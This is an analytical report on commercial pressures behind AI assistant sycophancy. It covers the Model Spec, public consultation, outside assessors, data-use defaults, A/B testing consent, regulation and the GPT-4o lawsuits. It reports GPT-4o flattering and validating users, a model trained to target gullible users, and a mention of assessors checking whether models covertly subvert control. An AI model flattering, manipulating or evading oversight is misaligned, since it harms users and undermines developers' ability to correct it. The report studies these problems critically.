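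Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, pointed out a weakness in that restraint. The February 2025 revision moved every rule inside the chain of command, so whoever controlled the top level could change all the others. The October version partly fixes this, since even OpenAI's own system messages can't override a root rule. OpenAI can still rewrite the root rules, but it would have to do so publicly to keep the published Spec accurate.

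These positions suit different decisions. Users can choose the length and tone of an answer, because a bad choice does them little harm and they can reverse it. The public has its best claim to a say in how much weight training gives to retention, because that weight affects everyone who uses the model, no individual can change it, and the company profits from setting it too high.

### Asking a thousand people

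OpenAI has asked members of the public how a model should answer prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 of these prompts. Every prompt came with four answers, one from GPT-4o and three that OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer.

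To rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the researchers gave the text to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to apply it. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, people and the ranker ordered roughly one of the six pairs in each set of four answers differently, compared with three for a random ranking. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

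The 80 percent agreement is weaker evidence that people endorse the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people without reading the Spec. Running the same model with no Spec, or with one that contained some deliberately unpopular rules, would show how much the Spec contributed to the agreement. If the model agreed with people 78 percent of the time without the Spec, the 80 percent figure would be almost no evidence that people endorse it.

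OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as a conversation in which people would have wanted the assistant to respond to a hint of suicidal intent. However, this method doesn't scale to a million participants, because a researcher can't read that many explanations.

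OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy and product changes already under way. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the guidelines on political content as one area of change. Reviewers worried, among other things, that a permissive rule might enable mass manipulation. That is a fair reason to overrule a survey, because nobody can see such a risk by reading one conversation at a time.

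The exercise was therefore a consultation, and OpenAI made the final decisions. It didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant. Proposed changes were also less likely to be adopted the higher they would have ranked in the chain of command, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most. The sample was also too small to represent many countries separately. Outside the United States, it averaged about 37 people per country, which gives a margin of error of around 16 percentage points even for a random sample, and this one included only people who could read English.

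The choice of questions is a bigger limitation where the influence of product teams is concerned. OpenAI asked participants to judge single answers, not to weigh one principle against another. It also didn't ask how much honesty they would give up for a more pleasant assistant, or whether return visits should help decide which model it releases. People could answer such questions if someone explained them. A company might show participants two candidate models, tell them that one brings 2 percent more users back each day and corrects 5 percent fewer false beliefs, and ask which model it should release. The answers would bear on the second, third and fourth powers, which public consultations have not yet addressed.

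### What outside assessors examine

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four independent research groups would assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. The table's last column covers whether each group might notice a model that had learned to flatter users.

| Assessor | Subject | Would it notice flattery? |
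|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Probably not, since a flattering model needn't hide anything from OpenAI |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run | Perhaps, if that run includes rewards based on approval |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for post-training | Most likely, since a missing or weak sycophancy test is such a gap |
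| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Perhaps, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment in the programme comes close to covering product-driven behaviour but doesn't include it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months testing four claims, the first of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. To do this, Apollo will see relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Much the same material could show whether training gave models an incentive to please users at the users' own expense, but that isn't among the four claims.

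The assessors' access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This restriction would have mattered in April 2025, when GPT-4o passed its official tests even though staff had reportedly discussed its sycophancy in a Slack channel.

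OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo's terms do give it some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

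Other outside testing focuses even more on severe dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessment in terms of "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Microsoft's work with the American and British governments includes national security evaluations, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Companies mostly do their own testing of effects on ordinary users. The safety document for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 includes OpenAI's own tests on mental health and, for the first time, a dedicated set on how the model treats teenagers.

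Outside experts are scarce, and there is a case for assigning them to weapons risks, because a model that helps someone build a weapon could lead to the deaths of people who have never used it. But a company has little to gain from such a model, whereas a slightly more flattering one may bring it more customers. Independent checks are most valuable where the company's interests might bias its own checks, so there is a good argument for moving at least one outside assessor to problems like flattery.

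OpenAI could give such an assessor a list of the candidate models it considered for each of its last ten releases, with each candidate's reward weights, A/B results and sycophancy score, and the reason the company chose the one it released. The assessor could then, without reading anyone's conversations, count how often the company picked a more sycophantic model because more people came back to it.

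## User consent, data use and the law

When users accept an AI company's terms, they agree to what it may do with their conversations and which versions of the model it may test on them. The main assistants have a setting for the use of conversations, but there is rarely one for testing.

### What the default settings allow

OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex unless the user opts out, but it doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The consumer default applies to the paid Plus and Pro plans as well as the free one.

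Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats until 2025, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026). It then told existing users that after October 8, 2025, they would have to choose a training setting to keep using Claude. Engadget lists the setting as on by default.

Google ties training to a setting called Keep activity, which also saves chat history, so users can't keep their history without allowing training. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge the answers and write better ones for the models to learn from. Google removes the link to the user's account before it sends chats to outside reviewers. It doesn't train on voice recordings or shared video unless the user agrees, so it can work with an opt-in for data it considers sensitive enough.

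Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data. Briceño (2025) reported for PolitiFact that US users cannot opt out, though Meta doesn't train on private messages between people. Meta said in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that both people and software review chats with its AI.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | Human review | Business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default | Contractors read some chats | Off by default |
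| Anthropic | On by default, according to Engadget | Anthropic confirms that it uses some | Separate commercial terms |
| Google | On by default, through Keep activity | Reviewers read a subset | Work and school accounts may have separate terms |
| Meta | On, with no opt-out in the US | People and software review chats | Meta may also use messages that customers send to a business's Meta-powered AI |

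The names of these settings don't help users much. OpenAI's is "Improve the model for everyone" and Anthropic's is "Help improve our AI models". These labels are true but don't mention human review. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said such wording obscures what the companies are doing by appealing to people's sense of social good (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings*).

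Since December 16, 2025, Meta has also used chats in most regions to choose posts and ads, so a conversation about hiking can lead to ads for boots. It excludes topics such as health, religion and politics from ad targeting (Meta, 2025). Using chats for ads gives Meta an additional reason to want long conversations, because each one may reveal an interest that advertisers will pay for. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats for ads.

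Europeans have more control. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) reports that people in the EU and the UK can object to Meta's use of their information for AI, and that two Instagram users showed that Meta had approved their objections. Cole writes that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires explicit consent, but consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Google mostly relies on another, its "legitimate interests", when it uses chats to improve its models. A company that uses this ground doesn't have to ask first, but people have a right to object. European users therefore also have to act if they don't want to contribute their data.

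### What opting out does not undo

Opting out can't remove what a model has already learned. The companies differ in how they treat old chats that they have stored but not yet used:

- **OpenAI** promises only that new conversations won't be used. The headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) points out that opting out does not remove earlier eligible chats.
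- **Anthropic** stops using stored chats in future training runs, though not in runs that have already started, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* Engadget's general warning that old chats can still be used is therefore too broad.
- **Google** keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Feedback on Gemini can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any files in them, so someone who rates a recipe in the evening may also send Google a question they asked about a blood test that morning.

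Companies may still use or review some conversations whatever settings the user chooses. Anthropic may use conversations that its safety classifiers flag to improve its safety models. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Google stores chats for 72 hours when Keep activity is off, and people may still review them to protect users and the public. For a single sensitive conversation, a temporary or incognito chat is usually the simplest protection, since all three companies exclude these from ordinary training.

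### Whose preferences reach training

These rules also affect the kind of answers the model is trained to give. Suppose an assistant has 600 personal users, 30 percent of whom prefer concise answers, and 400 business users, 80 percent of whom do. Half of all users then prefer concise answers. If the company trains only on data from personal accounts, it will find that only 30 percent do, and may make answers longer for everyone.

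Opt-outs can distort the data further. If 20 percent of the personal users who like concise answers opt out, but only 10 percent of the others do, their share falls to about 28 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows how large such differences are, but people who look for a privacy setting probably differ from those who don't.

The exception for feedback adds another bias. Users who have opted out contribute only the conversations they rate, and people often rate at the end of a pleasant chat, so these users' ordinary, unrated conversations are missing from the data.

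A company can reduce these biases without collecting anyone's chats against their will. It could pay a representative group of users, including people with business accounts, to share and rate conversations, and give that data more weight where ordinary data is scarce. OpenAI already lets API customers opt in to sharing feedback and test data, but customers who volunteer may not resemble the rest.

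### Consent to an experiment

The companies describe these settings as controls on training and don't say that turning training off removes an account from A/B tests. Consent to those tests usually comes from general language in the terms. Google, for example, lists measuring performance and understanding how people use its services among its purposes for using data. Such language seems adequate for a test of a faster model or a new button, but a test of how warmly or often a model agrees with people may change what they feel or believe.

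Facebook's emotional contagion study is the best-known precedent. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some people saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. In their own posts, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words.

The effect was tiny, but the study caused an uproar when it appeared in 2014 because nobody had asked the participants. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether the study had fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out. Facebook responded with a stricter internal review for research on sensitive subjects such as emotions.

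A chatbot could have a much larger effect than a rearranged news feed. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, one short chat with a flattering chatbot changed how people judged their own quarrels. A university team normally needs an ethics board's approval and participants' consent to run such an experiment, while a company can make much the same comparison on a million users under its terms of service.

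OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran a study of the first kind, recruiting 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. The finding still gives a company a reason to check on people's wellbeing when a test version makes them return more often.

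The main argument against special consent for A/B tests is that companies change their models anyway. Without a test, everyone gets the change at once and nobody learns what it did. Some people object to a test comparing two versions but would accept either version if a company imposed it on everyone, which the legal scholar Michelle Meyer calls the "A/B illusion." If a new model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a test on 1 percent of 500 million users would harm 500 people, while an untested release would harm 50,000.

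That is a good argument for testing, but only if the test can detect the harm. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o in April 2025 couldn't detect sycophancy, so it exposed the first group of users without protecting everyone else. The argument also doesn't justify keeping the test secret afterwards.

Telling users the details in advance would spoil many experiments, because people who know that a company is testing flattery will look for it. A company could instead ask users once whether they are willing to take part in tests of the model's manner, and publish what it tested when each experiment ends. Before the test, someone outside the product team could check that it measures the likely harms and has a rule for stopping early. The company could also leave out teenagers and people who have recently shown signs of distress. Tests of speed or layout wouldn't need these safeguards.

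Telling users also matters after something has gone wrong. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI, after withdrawing the April update, had told users what kind of answers they had been getting. A public blog post reaches people who follow technology news, but probably not someone who stopped taking medication because ChatGPT had praised the decision.

### Laws and inquiries on engagement

In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Chai AI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release, allow independent audits and directly notify users who had been exposed to harmful ones. They also asked the companies to separate revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety.

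That last request addresses the problem with the April 2025 update, but "revenue" is too narrow a word, because people in a launch meeting can choose the version with the best retention without mentioning money. A more useful rule would be that the person responsible for retention can't overrule a safety objection.

The attorneys general warned in the letter that companies might already be breaking the law, and states can sue under their consumer protection laws. The letter itself isn't a law, and the table shows how it compares with other measures.

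| Measure | What it covers | Force and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter | Sycophantic and delusional outputs | Not binding; asked for commitments by January 16, 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Suicide protocols and reminders that the user is talking to AI | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide protocols, disclosure and extra protection for minors | In force since January 1, 2026; annual reports start in July 2027 |
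| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | How companies test companion chatbots and make money from engagement | Study opened in September 2025; its orders demand information, not changes to products |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people | Ban in force since February 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2025 |

The two state laws mostly regulate what surrounds the conversation, such as reminders to users. In California, the operator of a companion chatbot must remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators removed that part. A company can therefore comply with the law and still train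 a model to make sessions longer.

Both laws define a companion chatbot by what it does, such as sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so they may apply to a general assistant that has memory. They could also face a federal challenge, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws, though an executive order can't repeal them.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is more directly related to training. The agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they measure harm, especially to children, before and after release. Their answers could show which metrics they use to decide on a launch. But such studies can take years. The agency ordered similar information from social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report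 in September 2024.

The EU's ban, as written, is the broadest of these measures. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

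Most engagement tactics probably don't do enough harm to meet this threshold. A teaser that gets someone to send three more messages is annoying, but it does no significant harm. The case is stronger against an AI companion that persuades a lonely user to stay up every night and drop their friends. The law covers a technique's effect as well as its objective, so a company can't avoid liability just by showing that it intended no harm. But lawyers can still argue about whether a habit the model developed from training on ratings is "purposefully" manipulative. A company that saw the habit in its A/B test data and released the model anyway would have a weaker defence.

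A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model that singled out gullible users, and gullibility isn't on that list. Some of the people most easily harmed by flattery may therefore have to rely on the general ban.

Georgetown Law notes that ten days before OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update, it removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before launch under its Preparedness Framework. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, so OpenAI might not have caught the chatbot's flattery even if it had kept the category.

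### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed the first in August. Four more followed in November, along with three lawsuits from people who said ChatGPT had caused them serious psychological harm.

The plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o was a defective product. They say OpenAI designed it to keep people talking through its memory, humanlike warmth and tendency to validate what users said, and that these features created dependence. They also say the company shortened safety testing to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google. They attribute the harm to OpenAI's design decisions and treat any single wrong answer as a result of them.

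OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, it argued that Adam had a long history of suicidal thoughts, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards. It also cited its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and prohibit users from bypassing protections. On engagement in general, the company told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement".

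The terms of use are a weak defence against a claim about design. A teenager who ticks a box hasn't consented to training that makes the model more agreeable, and probably has no idea that this is possible. The evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested getting help is a stronger defence because it concerns what the product did. But OpenAI acknowledged after the suit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. If so, a design that lengthens conversations also weakens the safeguards OpenAI relies on in its defence.

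In its answer, OpenAI also blamed "unforeseeable" use. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Years earlier, she had tested OpenAI's technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on suicide.

The plaintiffs will also have to show which version of the model did what. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released the update that won its A/B test, so that update can't have caused his death, though it may be evidence of the company's priorities. The relevant records are those for earlier versions of GPT-4o, including the late-March version that OpenAI later restored. Unlike OpenAI's outside assessors, a court can order the company to hand over reward weights, test results and Slack messages.

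When OpenAI filed its answer, no court had decided whether designing GPT-4o for engagement made it defective. An early ruling on a similar claim came in a Florida case against Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had used its companion chatbot before his death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was to blame.
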